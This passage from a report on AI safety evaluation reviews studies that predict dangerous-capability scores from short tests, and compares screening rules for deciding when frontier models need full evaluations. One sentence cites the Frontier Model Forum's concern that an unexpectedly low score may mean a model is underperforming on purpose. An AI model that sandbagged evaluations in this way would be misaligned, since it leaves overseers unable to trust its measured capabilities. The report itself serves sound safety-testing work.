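A screening rule could use a short evaluation instead of a rating, and several research groups have tried to predict the results of long evaluations from short ones. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, used 100 questions chosen from ordinary benchmarks to predict how 14 models would score on four agent benchmarks. They left each model out in turn and predicted its scores using data from the other 13. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average and ranked 84% of model pairs correctly, at less than 1% of the cost of the full evaluations. The team suggests using such predictions to decide which models need a full evaluation.

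However, none of the four benchmarks measures a dangerous capability. The method chose 65 questions about images to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, which involves only text and code, because those questions best separated the leading models. The method was probably measuring general ability, so it could miss a gain that came from specialised coding training. Song and colleagues expect larger errors for models built or trained differently from the ones used for calibration.

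In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) used only published scores, from 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They predicted the scores of 27 newly released models from older models' scores and five known scores for each new model. The median error was 4.83 points, compared with 9.2 points with one known score. The 4.83 figure includes the five known scores as zero errors, so the error on the scores they actually predicted was somewhat larger. If predictions are too low as often as they are too high, a model predicted to score 4.83 points below an alert threshold has at least a one in four chance of being above it.

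Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched twice, with different measures of error, for the ten benchmarks that best predict all the others. The Arena rating was available to both searches, but neither selected it. Both lists begin with GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, another set of very difficult academic questions. The search favours scores that companies publish often, which may partly explain these results.

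The method also estimates how reliable each prediction is. For the fifth of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was only 1.83 points. A developer could skip a test only when the prediction is rated reliable and is far below the threshold. But predictions are least reliable for models unlike any earlier one, which are the models a developer most needs to know about.

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) estimated models' benchmark scores from 10% of the questions. Their best method, which picks the most informative questions, had an average error of 1.5 points when the test models resembled the calibration models, but 10.5 points when they calibrated it on the weaker half of the models and tested it on the strongest 30%. Averaging a random 10% of the questions gave errors of 2.8 and 3.1 points in the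 same two tests. The best method tends to pick questions that about half of the calibration models get right, and a much stronger model may answer all of them correctly. It also tends to underestimate the best models, so a safety test that relied on it could miss dangerous gains.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) had already compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They found the same weakness and concluded that prediction "fails just when it is most needed".

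Short versions of agent tests preserve rankings much better than scores. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Across several ways of choosing tasks, the best rank correlations with the full results stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. But the R² for the scores, which matter for a capability threshold, fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the agents ran on unfamiliar software.

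*EarlyEval* (2026) instead saves money by stopping an agent partway through a task and predicting the outcome. This could be risky for long attacks because a model can start well and then stall, as GLM-5.2 did.

Only a few of these studies cover safety tests. One of them, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), shortened the biology part of WMDP. Its method estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates models, then chooses each new question based on the model's answers so far. With 78 of the 1,273 questions, it ranked models almost as the full test did (correlation 0.90). But 78 random questions reached 0.86, so most of the saving was possible because the test was longer than necessary. The study covers only single questions and answers, not long tasks.

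*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that about ten well-chosen questions can stand in for several safety benchmarks, at 97% to 99% lower cost. It also finds that no single "safety ability" summarizes all the benchmarks. A developer would therefore need a separate short test for each kind of risk.

### Four possible rules

Under the most cautious rule, a large enough rise in the cheap metric triggers a full test, and tests already planned go ahead even if the rise is small. This can only reduce the number of missed cases. It saves no money, and in the example with a correlation of 0.6, 23 of the 30 tests it triggers are false alarms. Developers also have less reason to hold a rating down, because a low rating doesn't exempt a model from planned tests. The Frontier Model Forum goes further and treats an unexpectedly low early score as a possible reason for more testing, because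 the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

A developer could instead track several cheap metrics and test a model for dangerous capabilities whenever any of them rises enough. Suppose two metrics each have a correlation of 0.6 with danger and are otherwise unrelated. If each flags its top 30%, the developer tests 46% of models and misses 8% of the dangerous gains. Using one metric to choose the same number of models would miss 12%. The advantage shrinks if both metrics miss the same gains. For example, neither chat ratings nor pretraining loss showed how much better o3 was than GPT-4.5 at hacking. Combining either one with a general capability score would work better than combining the two.

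Short automated tests in each danger area should work better than either rule, because they measure something much closer to the danger. Raising the correlation from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the missed cases from 26% to 2% without any extra full tests. At $5,000 per model, short tests for all 100 models would cost $500,000, a quarter of the price of one full test in the example. The Forum describes a similar practice, in which developers start with part of a benchmark and run the rest if the model scores close to a level of concern. Automated comparisons with earlier models take days, while closer tests of particular dangerous skills can take a couple of weeks.

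Developers would have to replace these short tests regularly, before models score too high for the tests to tell them apart, as happened with Cybench. Bowyer and colleagues' results also suggest drawing questions at random from a large, difficult set instead of choosing the ones that best separated last year's models. Developers should run the tests on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, before most of their staff can use the model.

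Testing at fixed intervals works even if helpfulness ratings don't correlate with dangerous capabilities, and developers can't avoid it by changing a model's style. However, with full tests every six months, a dangerous model that arrives at a random time goes untested for three months on average. At the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated in February 2026, the time horizon for hacking would grow about 2.4-fold between tests.

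The best screening rule may depend on the danger. Simulated hacking attacks are cheap enough to run on every new model, so a developer needs a cheap metric only as an extra trigger for testing. Laboratory trials in biology suit the fixed schedule that Ho and Berg proposed, with strong safeguards on new models until the results arrive.
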